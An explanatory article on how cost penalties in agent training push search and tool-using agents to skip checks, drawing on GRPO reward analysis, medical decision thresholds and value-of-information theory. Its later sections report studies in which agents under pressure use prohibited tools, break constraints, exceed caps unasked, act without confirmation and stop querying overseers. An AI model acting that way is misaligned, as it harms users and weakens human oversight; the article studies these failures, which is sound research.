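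That is an informed reading of selected transcripts, and the published comparisons cannot confirm it. None of MAI-DxO's five settings removes only Dr. Challenger. The comparison with plain o3 changes everything at once, including the instruction to consider cost. In the hand-sanitiser case, the decisive step came when Dr. Hypothesis suggested poisons inside the hospital in the first round, before there was a settled diagnosis to challenge.

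Ke and colleagues, whose work Braitsch and colleagues cite, found that groups of model agents that included a devil's advocate raised accuracy from 0% to 76% in a set of diagnostically challenging scenarios. Because accuracy started at zero, there were no correct diagnoses for the devil's advocate to overturn, so the experiment shows that such groups can correct wrong answers but not how many right ones they would lose. Grok 3's response to the abstention prompt shows that the loss can be considerable, and there is little reason to encourage more doubt in a model that already jumps between unrelated diagnoses.

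A designated sceptic also addresses some causes of early stopping better than others. It can propose a missing hypothesis or a test that might refute the current one, but it cannot correct an objective that undervalues evidence, and if it is the same model under another name, it may share the original's overconfidence. Its benefit will also depend on the patients. The NEJM cases are puzzles in which the obvious diagnosis is often wrong, whereas in an ordinary clinic it is usually right, and every attempt to refute it adds to the cost. To measure what the role contributes, researchers would have to run the same panel with and without it, at equal spending, on both ordinary and puzzling cases, and count the wrong diagnoses it corrects and the correct ones it overturns.

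## What cost penalties do to agents in training

The models that Braitsch and colleagues tested on blood-cancer cases stopped requesting information early, even though the scoring did not penalise requests. Adding a cost term to training gives an agent another reason to stop. Several groups have trained search and tool-using agents this way since 2025. Depending on the formula, the cost term made agents more accurate, slightly less accurate or almost useless.

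### From scores to habits

Most of these groups use a learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant. It repeats four steps:

1. The current model attempts the same question several times, often 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
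4. The algorithm makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change, and usually also how far the model can drift from its starting point.

The advantage normally applies to the whole attempt, so if an attempt with ten searches scores well, the algorithm reinforces all ten, including any that found nothing. If an attempt with no searches scores well, the algorithm reinforces answering from memory.

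### How a wrong guess comes out ahead

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and each search deducts 0.05 points. The model attempts a hard question four times. The table shows each attempt's reward, with the advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | All four answers wrong | Only the ten-search answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten searches | −0.50 (−1.07) | 0.50 (+1.57) |
| Eight searches | −0.40 (−0.53) | −0.40 (−1.00) |
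| Six searches | −0.30 (0) | −0.30 (−0.71) |
| No searches | 0 (+1.60) | 0 (+0.14) |

When every attempt at a question is wrong, the attempts differ only in cost, so the algorithm strongly reinforces guessing without searching. Even when the longest search succeeds, the wrong guess gets a slightly positive advantage because the other failed attempts cost more. An agent trained on many questions it cannot yet answer will therefore learn to stop searching on them, including those it could have answered with more practice.

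Lowering the penalty doesn't help when every answer is wrong. At 0.0005 per search, the differences between rewards are a hundred times smaller, but the standard deviation is too, so the advantages stay the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation can even train an agent to prefer the option with the lower average reward. Suppose ten searches lead to the right answer 5% of the time, a guess never does, and each search reduces the reward by 0.001. Searching earns 0.04 on average and guessing earns nothing, so the agent should search. But in a group of three searching attempts and one guess, all four are wrong 86% of the time, and the guess then gets an advantage of +1.73. In nearly all the other groups it gets about −0.56. The guess's average advantage is +1.40, so training pushes the agent towards guessing. Without the cost term, the all-wrong groups would have no effect, and the occasional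 successes would train the agent to search. Partial credit for near misses would weaken this effect, because the attempts would then differ in more than cost.

One remedy is to discard groups in which every answer is wrong. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud post-training team, 2026) does this with a variant of GRPO that learns only from groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This also discards groups in which every answer is right, where a cost penalty is most useful because it can favour the answers that used fewer resources.

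### Multiplying by correctness

Another remedy is to let cost affect only right answers. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, multiply three factors:

R = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × tool factor × length factor.

The tool factor falls as the agent makes more tool calls (uses of a search engine or other tool), and the length factor falls as it writes more text. A wrong answer earns zero whatever it cost, so a group with no right answers teaches the agent nothing about cost. They tested the design by training a 30-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward removed. Each cell gives accuracy and average calls per question:

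| Benchmark | No cost factors | Full reward | No correctness factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 64.1%, 25.4 calls | 69.9%, 20.1 calls | 13.6%, 0.07 calls |
| XBench | 78.0%, 15.5 calls | 77.0%, 10.9 calls | 44.0%, 1.4 calls |
| BrowseComp | 33.9%, 74.1 calls | 32.8%, 47.2 calls | 0.7%, 0.2 calls |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.3%, 31.1 calls | 27.8%, 19.5 calls | 12.4%, 1.2 calls |

The last column shows the most dramatic case of tool avoidance in this literature, but it is weak evidence about ordinary cost penalties, which are combined with a reward for correct answers. Without the correctness factor, the reward depends only on how sparingly the agent uses tools, so an agent gets the highest reward by answering immediately without looking anything up.

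Comparing the first two columns is more useful. The cost factors cut calls by between a fifth and just over a third. Accuracy rose by almost six percentage points on GAIA and fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the other three benchmarks. Xie and colleagues also say that fixed penalties bias agents towards brevity, but they did not train an agent with a fixed penalty, so they did not measure this bias.

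Telling the agent to make fewer tool calls worked less well than training it to do so. When a second model, already trained for web research, was instructed to avoid repeated checking and limit tool calls, its accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.7 points, and it made at most 12% fewer calls.

### Comparing with the cheapest success

A multiplied penalty needs a standard for how many calls are too many, since three searches may be wasteful on one question and too few on another. Several designs use the successful attempt with the fewest calls as the standard. Let *m* be the number of calls in the current attempt and *n* the number in that successful attempt.

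OTC, the 2025 method for raising the number of correct answers per tool call, introduced one such formula. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, adapted it to models that check scientific claims against charts and tables. They multiply the reward for a correct, properly formatted answer by

cos(mπ / (2m + 5)) if n = 0, and sin(mπ / (m + n)) if n > 0,

where 5 is the maximum number of calls. Both expressions equal 1 when m = n. If every attempt in the group fails, the factor is 1 for all of them.

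Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, add a bonus to half the answer's F1 score, a measure of its word overlap with the reference answer:

R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × exp(−0.75 × max(0, m − n)).

The agent gets the bonus only if F1 is at least 0.8. The value of *n* comes from all training so far, not just the current group, so one lucky guess permanently sets a question's standard to zero.

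Xie and colleagues use the relative excess δ = (m − n)/n, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and set

tool factor = 2e^(−δ) / (e^(−δ) + 1).

The three formulas treat the same extra calls very differently. The table shows what share of the full reward a completely right answer keeps, leaving out SlimSearcher's separate factor for length:

| Calls in cheapest success | Calls in this success | ToolSciVer | LightSearcher | SlimSearcher |
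|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

If one attempt guesses correctly without a search, SlimSearcher's published formula divides by a number close to zero, and every right answer that did use a search earns no more reward than a wrong one. This probably happens rarely on SlimSearcher's benchmarks, where most questions need many searches, but it would matter on easier questions.

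Multiplying by correctness also changes which searches are worth making. Under a fixed penalty, a search has to add enough percentage points of accuracy to cover its cost. Under a multiplied one, it has to raise the chance of being right by a large enough ratio. Compare a fixed penalty of 0.05 a search with LightSearcher's factor of 0.61 for two searches, assuming that guesses have sometimes succeeded and that wrong answers earn nothing:

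| Chance of being right: guess → after two searches | Fixed penalty favours | LightSearcher's reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% → 5% | Guessing (0.01 against −0.05) | Searching (0.03 against 0.01) |
| 62% → 100% | Searching (0.90 against 0.62) | Guessing (0.62 against 0.61) |

The correctness condition therefore preserves the incentive to search when a guess would almost certainly be wrong, but it does much less to preserve the incentive to check an answer that is probably right. An agent that is right 62% of the time from memory gets less reward on average if it makes two searches first, even if those searches would guarantee a correct answer.

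Lan and colleagues' own experiments show some harm of this kind. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several documents. With their reward alone, the model scored an F1 of 49.3 on HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, using 1.03 searches per question. A model trained without the cost term scored 51.3 using 2.16 searches. The gap was wider when another language model judged the answers, with scores of 58.1 and 63.1 respectively.

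The harm nearly disappeared when the training prompts also included written lessons drawn from earlier attempts and an example of a good one. With those aids, the agent trained with the cost term scored 54.1 with 1.62 searches, and the agent trained without it scored 54.5 with 2.06. The lessons' advice to search for specific details after identifying the key subjects may have offset the pressure to guess.

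On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four question sets, the trained agent made fewer searches on average before wrong answers (1.26) than before right ones (1.34). On the other three sets it searched more before wrong answers, as one would expect if harder questions take more work. Lan and colleagues suggest that the agent stops searching early on questions it is likely to get wrong. The difference is small, but its direction is consistent with the worked example of the four attempts.

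### Strong penalties early in training

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that a strong penalty early in training may stop an agent from exploring its tools, so that it learns to avoid them before it learns when they help. This is plausible, since an agent at that stage uses tools badly and its calls rarely help. But they direct the argument at OTC and did not train an agent with OTC to test it.

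They did vary the strength of their own penalty and found that accuracy fell when it was too large. Their design reduces the penalty on questions the model finds hard. If *d* is the share of attempts that failed and *c* the number of calls beyond the cheapest success, the reward is multiplied by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−βc).

With β = 1, the setting in the main experiments, an attempt that makes two extra calls keeps 95% of its reward when only one of 16 attempts succeeded, but 14% when all 16 did. For about the first 25 training steps, the strength of the penalty made little difference to performance. The paper attributes this to the formula, which takes away little reward while most of the model's attempts still fail.

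They also force at least two of the 16 attempts to use no tools. Ordinary training produces very few such attempts, so a developer can't otherwise tell whether the model needed its tools. The forced attempts let the developer compare results with and without tools on the same question.

Removing the cost-related part of the reward worsened the results. F1 on HotpotQA fell from 54.1 to 51.2 while calls rose from 1.99 to 3.49, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 90.0% to 87.6% with almost no change in calls. The paper with the most direct warning about tool avoidance therefore also contains evidence that a carefully limited penalty helps.

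### When a penalty raises accuracy

Zhou and colleagues report a larger benefit from training a four-billion-parameter model with the OTC-style factor. Compared with the same model trained without it, accuracy was 4.24 and 5.14 percentage points higher on two sets of scientific claims, tool calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, and the average response fell from 2,760 tokens to 1,362. The prompt given to both versions encouraged tool use, which may have exaggerated the difference by leading the unpenalised model to make unnecessary calls.

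In the theory of the value of information, free evidence never hurts an agent that can ignore useless results, but language models cannot always ignore them. When Zhou and colleagues gave five untrained models access to the tools, accuracy on one of the two sets fell for four of them and stayed the same for the fifth. A tool that misreads a chart adds a false number to the conversation, and irrelevant output takes up space in it. A penalty that removes such tool calls can therefore raise accuracy as well as save money.

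The penalty is also mild. A claim is either supported or refuted, so even a blind guess is right about half the time, and a success without tools is likely to set the standard. A correct answer after a single call then earns 90% of the full reward, so the call raises the expected reward if it increases accuracy from 50% to just over 55%.

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained agents on 20 simulated services, including banking, e-mail and shopping, whose state changes with each action. Part of their reward counts how many steps of a reference solution the agent completed. This alone encourages extra calls, because each one is another chance to match a step. They therefore subtract

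0.15 × 0.5 × max(0, calls − B) / B,

where the budget B is the number of calls in the reference solution plus 50%, rounded up. A task with four reference calls allows six before any deduction. They retrained a four-billion-parameter model without the deduction, and again with a budget that allowed no extra calls:

| Deduction for extra calls | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
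| Beyond reference + 50% | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Beyond reference | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

In Abdelaziz and colleagues' results, removing the efficiency penalty lowered scores by 5.7 points in total across the three benchmarks. They describe the loss as about nine points, but that figure matches the version with the stricter budget, which lost 9.3. The stricter version did worse than the version with no penalty on two of the three benchmarks, so the experiment supports a penalty that leaves room for exploration and counts against a tight one.

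Even this conclusion is uncertain. When a different language model generated the training data and the rest of the method stayed the same, the same four-billion-parameter model scored 6.4 points lower on the first benchmark. The paper describes the results of that comparison as within noise. If so, the four-point drop on that benchmark after removing the penalty could be noise too. The method also requires a reference solution for every task, so the developer must already know roughly how many calls each task needs.

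### Rewarding effort

If penalties can make agents search too little, a developer might pay them to search more. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, do this for web searches in which the right document may appear only after many rewordings of the query. An answer earns up to 0.9 points for accuracy, with partial credit, and the agent receives a bonus of

min(0.005 × calls, 0.15) × accuracy points.

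A wrong answer gets no bonus, and the bonus reaches its maximum of 15% at 30 calls. It is too small to make up for a worse answer. A mostly correct answer with the full bonus earns 0.78, less than a fully correct one earns without it.

When every answer in a group is fully correct, however, the attempts differ mainly in the number of calls. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns a bonus of half a percent per call into a strong push towards more calls, up to 30. A penalty has the opposite effect when every answer is wrong. With the bonus, an agent could learn to search for things it already knows. Nong and colleagues did not train a version without the bonus, so its effect is unknown.

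An agent can learn to avoid tools even when there is no penalty for calling them. In one experiment, the agent could normally work with up to 128,000 tokens of text at a time. Halving this limit during training made tool use collapse, even though the agent still received a bonus for calls. The share of attempts that produced a valid answer fell from 99.9% to 67.0%, and accuracy on XBench fell from 59.8% to 22.8%. Long searches that hit the limit ended without an answer and received no reward, so training favoured short ones. A developer who sees an agent searching less should check for limits on length and time as well as explicit penalties.

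*SearchArt* rewards agents for taking a moderate number of turns. The turn reward starts at −1 for extremely short attempts, rises to 1 over a middle range, and falls back to −1 at the maximum length. The paper says that too little reasoning ends attempts prematurely, but it documents the opposite problem. Many of the attempts that ran out of room had been repeating searches that found little.

The system adds this turn reward to the reward for a correct answer instead of multiplying the two. A wrong answer of medium length therefore scores higher than an equally wrong short one, which may encourage the agent to keep looking but also rewards it for padding. If the turn reward had a weight above 0.5, a wrong answer of ideal length could outscore a right one given almost immediately.

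In use, *SearchArt* relies on a more direct safeguard, a tool that rates from 0 to 100 how well the evidence supports a proposed answer. The agent may give the answer only if the rating is above 90. Otherwise it must keep searching or abstain. How well this safeguard works depends on how accurate the ratings are.

### Estimating first and choosing second

In all the methods so far, the learning algorithm uses one number to teach the agent both how likely it is to be right and how to act on that likelihood. Calibrate-Then-Act, by Ding and colleagues, separates the two by estimating the relevant probabilities outside the agent and putting them in its prompt. The agent then weighs them against the costs.

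In one experiment, a small reasoning model answered obscure factual questions and could retrieve a document first. Retrieval multiplied the reward for a right answer by a discount γ, which varied from 0.1 to 0.65 between questions and which the prompt stated. If *p* is the chance of being right from memory and *q* the chance after retrieval, the agent should retrieve when

q × γ ≥ p.

Penalties multiplied by correctness create the same ratio test, but here the agent receives an estimate of *p* and doesn't have to learn the rule by trial and error.

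To estimate *p*, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and then corrected the reply using its record on other questions. The correction reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. They argue that it would be hard to make this correction through ordinary reinforcement learning, because long training on factual questions makes a model more likely to memorise the facts.

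| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, given estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The estimates improved the reward only slightly, but with them the model's choices followed the retrieval penalty much more closely. The policy with the highest reward was 6.6 percentage points less accurate than always retrieving. Giving up that accuracy is the correct response to such steep penalties, and better calibration can't make up for a penalty that the developer has set too high.

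A second experiment tested the effect of training. The agent had to read a data file whose format it could guess from the file's name, check with small tests or discover by running code. Testing and running code both reduced its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to run a test before its first attempt at the code in every case, even when running the code would have reduced its reward less. When the prompt included estimates of the likely format, the trained agent adjusted its choices to the size of the penalties, and its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 without the estimates. Accuracy was above 99% in both versions.

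A cost term in training can thus lead an agent either to test too little or to follow a fixed routine that ignores the prices. The fixed routine is wasteful when tests are expensive, but it may be safer than testing too little. Keeping the estimates separate also lets a developer compare them with actual outcomes and correct them without retraining the agent.

### Harms too rare for these benchmarks

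These experiments measure whether an agent still answers questions correctly when it makes fewer calls. Almost all treat a wrong answer as a lost point, whatever its consequences would be. Many also count every call equally. Xie and colleagues, for instance, assign the same cost to every tool, which they list as a limitation because real tools differ in price and delay. Chen and colleagues note that existing benchmarks consist mostly of hard problems, so they are poorly suited to measuring unnecessary tool use on easy ones.

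Rare harms barely affect such results. Suppose a check prevents a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000. An agent that stops making the check loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which is too little to distinguish from chance on these benchmarks. A test set of 1,000 questions, the size Lan and colleagues used for each benchmark, would contain only one such case on average.

The simulated bank of Abdelaziz and colleagues comes closest to a setting where a missing check could do damage, because transfers there change account balances. Suppose the reference solution to a task has four calls and the agent adds a fifth to confirm the recipient's details, using a tool that the reference solution doesn't include. The budget allows six calls, so the efficiency penalty is zero. But another part of the reward, with a weight of 0.2, is the share of calls whose tool names appear in the reference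 solution. The extra check lowers that share from 100% to 80%, which reduces the reward by 0.04 points, about twice what the agent would have lost under the strict budget. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for skipping the check unless the reference solution includes it.

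## Why checks against rare harms get skipped

A safety-relevant check, such as confirming a recipient's details before a bank transfer, is useful mainly for preventing a rare, serious harm rather than for making the usual answer more accurate. Objectives built from accuracy and cost undervalue such checks because accuracy counts every error equally. A wrong diagnosis loses one point whether it leaves a rash untreated for a week or kills the patient.

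### A lethal disease with a 2% probability

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 95% to a common, mild disease, 2% to a lethal but treatable one, and 3% to a harmless one. A perfect test for the lethal disease costs $500. Without the test, the agent names the mild disease and is right 95% of the time. The test raises that to 97%. If a correct answer is worth $10,000, that gain is worth $200, so the agent skips the test. If missing the lethal disease costs $1 million, the test is worth $20,000, or 40 times its price.

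Other objectives also undervalue the test for the lethal disease. An agent that maximises accuracy per dollar should buy it only if the case has already cost more than $23,750, because the test adds only 0.004 percentage points of accuracy per dollar. An agent that stops at 90% confidence will have stopped before buying it. Expected information gain ranks a perfect test for the harmless third disease (0.19 bits) above the test for the lethal one (0.14 bits), because a diagnosis with a 3% probability is more uncertain than one with a 2% probability.

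A developer could raise the value of a correct answer to $25,000, which is enough for the agent to buy the test. But the agent would then also pay up to $750 to detect the harmless disease. When all errors have the same price, the agent buys the test for the lethal disease only if that price is high enough to make it overpay for every other distinction.

### The threshold approach

Medicine has long had a method that starts from harms and benefits instead of accuracy. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease at which a doctor's best choice changes. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

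The formulas need two amounts. B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. If no test is available, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H / (H + B). A test adds its sensitivity, *s*, which is the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, *q*, the share of healthy patients it clears. With *k* for the test's own price and risks, the thresholds are

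testing threshold = [(1 − q)H + k] / [(1 − q)H + sB]

test-treatment threshold = [qH − k] / [qH + (1 − s)B].

For a perfect test, the first formula reduces to k / B. If the test costs $500 and B is $1 million, the doctor should test whenever the probability of the lethal disease is above 0.05%. An agent that earns $10,000 for a correct answer is in effect using $10,000 for B, which raises the threshold to 5%. The doctor would therefore test a patient with a 2% risk and the agent would not, although both apply the same rule to the same probabilities.

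Tuberculosis shows how far the thresholds move with the stakes. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review a study that presented doctors with hypothetical patients who had HIV and possible tuberculosis. From the doctors' choices and the accuracy of a rapid molecular test, the study derived these thresholds for patients in hospital:

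| Patient's condition | Test above | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8.2% | 97% |
| Unstable | 0.08% | 23% |

Testing an unstable patient for tuberculosis is worthwhile at about a hundredth of the probability that would justify testing a stable one. But if the probability is above 23%, the doctor should treat the unstable patient without testing, since even a negative result would leave tuberculosis likely enough to need treatment. Higher stakes therefore justify more testing when a disease is improbable and less when it is fairly probable. An agent that ran more tests whenever it recognised danger would test too much in the second case.

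Someone still has to choose values for B and H, and the choice matters. In a survey from Rwanda summarised by de Rooij and colleagues, health professionals' intuitive threshold for treating tuberculosis was a 52.5% probability of disease, while a calculation from published risks gave 2.7%. The gap probably arises in part because doctors count a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from an untreated disease. A developer who took the harms from a survey of doctors would therefore build a very different agent from one who calculated them from mortality figures.

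### A check that leaves accuracy unchanged

The test in the medical example makes the agent slightly more accurate, but some of the most valuable checks don't improve accuracy at all. Suppose a software agent is about to run a migration, a change to the structure of a live database. The migration fails 2% of the time, and the agent then restores the database from a backup, which is unusable 5% of the time. The agent therefore loses the database in one run in 1,000. If a lost database costs $500,000, the average loss is $500 a run. A $1 check that catches 98% of bad backups in time to make new ones would reduce that loss by $490.

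The agent completes the migration 98% of the time with or without the check, so the check is worth nothing to an agent scored on completed migrations. If the rest of the run costs $10, adding the check lowers the number of successes per $100 from 9.8 to 8.9. Raising the value of a successful migration doesn't make the check worthwhile, because the check adds no successes.

More training wouldn't help either. Over many thousands of runs the agent would lose some databases, but a failed migration gets no reward whether or not the backup works, so losing the data doesn't lower the reward further. A limit on failed migrations has the same problem, because it treats all failures alike whether or not data is lost. The check would have value only under an error constraint that specifically covers lost databases.

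Multiplying the cost term by correctness preserves the incentive to search on hard questions, but it does not protect the backup check. In 72% of groups of 16 attempts, all 16 migrations succeed, so the attempts differ only in how many calls they made. If the successful run with the fewest calls made four, a run that made a fifth to check the backup would get 74% of the full reward under LightSearcher's formula, so training would discourage the check.

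### Harm that the score never records

The score may also miss a harm because it falls on someone else. If the database belongs to a customer, the agent's recorded costs can be a few dollars of computing time while the customer loses $500,000. Testing a coughing patient for tuberculosis protects the people in neighbouring beds, but a score for that patient's diagnosis doesn't count that benefit.

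Other harms appear after scoring has ended. SDBench ends each case at the diagnosis, so no simulated patient ever takes a drug. An agent trained on it would have no reason to ask about drug allergies unless the answer helped to identify the disease. In software, a benchmark usually ends when the tests pass, but a bad backup may go unnoticed until the next failure, months later.

A check can also lower an agent's score by requiring it to act on what it finds. Suppose company policy requires an agent that finds a bad backup to stop and call an engineer, and the benchmark counts a stopped run as a failure. The check finds a bad backup in 4.9% of runs, so it lowers the success rate from 98% to 93.2%. If a success is worth $10,000, the check reduces the agent's average reward by $480 a run. The agent would score higher by skipping the check even if the check were free.

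This seems to contradict a well-known theorem, proved by I. J. Good in 1967, that a coherent decision-maker always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The proof is that after seeing the evidence, the decision-maker can still make the decision that looked best beforehand, and doing so whatever the result gives the same average payoff as before. The decision-maker switches only if a result makes another decision better, so the average payoff never falls.

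The theorem requires that the decision-maker can still act as if it had never looked, and that looking doesn't change the reward for any decision. The company's policy breaks both conditions for the agent, which may go ahead if it hasn't checked the backup but not if it has found the backup to be bad, so checking only hurts its score. The theorem still holds for the company, which can use the information and gains from the check as long as each interruption costs less than about $10,000.

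The theorem also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities, under the plausible decision rules. A language model that can judge a backup only as "probably fine" may resemble those agents more than it resembles Good's ideal agent.

### Results that SDBench generates

Benchmarks can make safety-relevant checks look less useful than they are. SDBench's gatekeeper originally replied "Not Available" when a published case lacked a requested result. In pilot studies, Nori and colleagues found that this reply revealed which requests departed from the original doctors' approach and discouraged other reasonable lines of inquiry. The gatekeeper now generates the missing result and doesn't mark it as generated.

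Generating results solved that problem but may discourage agents from testing for a second illness. Suppose a patient with a rare infection might also have an early cancer that the original doctors never looked for. If the agent orders a scan for the cancer, the gatekeeper will presumably report a normal result, since a tumour would fit poorly with the published case. Tests for a second illness would then repeatedly find nothing, and an agent trained on the benchmark would learn not to order them. This effect is inferred from the benchmark's design rather than measured, and it would matter far more in training than in a one-off evaluation.

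The grading rubric creates a similar incentive more explicitly. An answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one scores three out of five, which counts as wrong. This rule usefully stops agents from listing every disease they can think of, but an agent that found a real second illness would score better by leaving it out.

### Asking a person

Asking a person a question also costs money because it takes their time. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a user wants a folder deleted, and asking takes $5 of the user's time. If a mistaken deletion costs the user $2,000, the question is worth up to $20. If the agent's score counts the mistake as one failed task worth $100, the question is worth only up to $1, so the agent deletes the folder without asking.

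*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) analyses a general version of this problem. The agent earns a reward for every action but sees that reward only if it pays a query cost, *c*, for example to have a person evaluate the action. It tries to maximise total reward minus total query costs, so it should query only when the value of the information exceeds *c*.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options whose average rewards never change. The best strategy is to query for a while and then never again. If a query isn't worth making today, it won't be worth making tomorrow, when the agent will know no more and have less time to use the answer. This reasoning fails if the rewards can change. An agent that had stopped asking about deletions would not learn of the company's new rule on keeping records.

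Some situations arise whatever the agent does, such as the opening position in chess. Krueger and colleagues point out that the agent should never give up anything to learn the reward there, because the answer cannot affect its choices. But a human overseer might want to hear about those situations, because a person can change the task or shut the agent down. In this framework, a question's value includes only what the agent can do with the answer, not what the person can do after being asked.

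The agent can also make too few queries by its own standard if it values them one at a time, as the one-step planner does at 80% confidence. To avoid this, Krueger and colleagues estimate how many queries in a row it would take to change the agent's decision, multiply that number by the query cost *c*, and compare the result with the expected loss from committing now. In their experiments, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it performed more consistently as the query cost varied.

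How much an agent should ask also depends on the structure of the task. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a test environment called Early Fork, where every later reward bears on the agent's first choice, so the agent should ask to see all of them. A fixed number of questions per task would be too small there and wasteful elsewhere.

### Experiments with agents under pressure

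Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put agents under pressure and recorded whether they broke safety rules. None of them isolates how cost affects whether an agent runs a safety-relevant check, although some come close.

The largest study, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), gave 12 models tasks with two tools for completing each one. The instructions prohibited one tool and explained the damage it would do. The other tool was safe but always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages pressing it to finish, citing, for example, deadlines, financial losses or scarce resources. On average, the models used the prohibited tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models acknowledged more than 99% of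 the time that the tool was prohibited.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of cost alone. The messages about scarce resources mention the price of using tools, but they also mention shrinking memory, unreliable data and other problems. Runs under pressure could last 156 turns, compared with 12 without it, so the models had many more opportunities to use a prohibited tool. Using one after the permitted tool has failed also differs from skipping a check that would have worked.

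Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, describe how a tight limit on time or steps can leave an agent unable to complete every required check, so that it must either fail the task or skip a safety check. Their main experiments created conflicts between a goal and a rule, such as a deadline that only a flight could meet and a ban on air travel. Under high pressure, the share of safety constraints that GPT-4o satisfied fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Having the model criticise its own plan first did not prevent the decline in safety.

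Unlike GPT-4o, three of the five models became both less compliant and less successful under high pressure, so breaking rules did not reliably improve success. The results compare low with high pressure as a whole, and do not separate the effect of a shortage of money or time from that of an urgent user.

Giving an agent a target can be enough to cause violations. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic settings. They committed violations nobody had asked for in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases, depending on the model. In one comparison, every model refused an explicit request to exceed a cap, but several exceeded it without being asked when they had a return target to meet. Testing whether the models refuse bad instructions would not have revealed these violations.

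The clearest descriptions of omitted steps come from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates test scenarios and classifies the failures. In 19 failures, an agent under deadline pressure took an exploratory or ambiguous request as permission to act, and changed something without explicit confirmation. In another group, pressure to complete the task led an agent to take a high-impact action without adequately checking its side effects or whether the agent could undo the action. This closely resembles the backup example. But a count of failures doesn't show how often agents skip these checks, or how often the same agents would have made them without a deadline.

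In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a simulated client tells the agent to skip its evaluation data because "if it runs, we'll trust it". The agent passes only if it protects the validation step and points out the risk of skipping it. In another scenario, an impatient client presses the agent to shorten a careful plan. Both scenarios test whether an agent will defend a check when a person objects to it. A cost penalty would discourage the check without a person for the agent to argue with.

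*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) offers a more useful design. Each of its 40 scenarios ties the agent's performance to a business target and comes in two versions. One orders the agent to achieve the outcome, and the other only gives it an incentive to do so. A study of cost would need the same two versions, because an agent told to save money may reasonably conclude that its user has accepted the risk.

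In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a budget by running coding agents on program repairs with and without a token limit, and with and without telling the agents about it. A comparison group had the same limit but saw an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the main experiment, a medium limit that the agents didn't know about cut the share of programs repaired from 73.5% to 53.5%. The share was 2.8 percentage points lower when agents were told about the limit than when they saw the irrelevant sentence, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents told about a limit that wasn't enforced used only 8% fewer tokens than agents that saw no limit.

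The experiment measured only whether the repaired program passed its tests, so it could not detect when an agent skipped a check that had no effect on the test results. Adding an optional backup check to the same design and randomly varying its cost would supply the missing evidence. For now, the claim that cost penalties make agents drop safety-relevant checks is based on calculations from the objectives and on experiments with other kinds of pressure. Announcing a budget had a small effect, which suggests that any such habit is more likely to come from training than from a sentence in a prompt.

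### When extra checks do harm

A developer might respond by rewarding every check against a serious harm, but tests do damage too. The test for the lethal disease was perfect, and real ones are not. Suppose it detects 90% of patients with the disease and correctly clears 95% of those without it, and that treating someone unnecessarily does $50,000 of harm. The results for 1,000 patients depend heavily on how common the disease is:

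| Probability of the lethal disease | Harm prevented | Harm from false alarms | Cost of tests | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $18 million | $2.45 million | $0.5 million | $15.05 million |
| 0.2% | $1.8 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | −$1.2 million |

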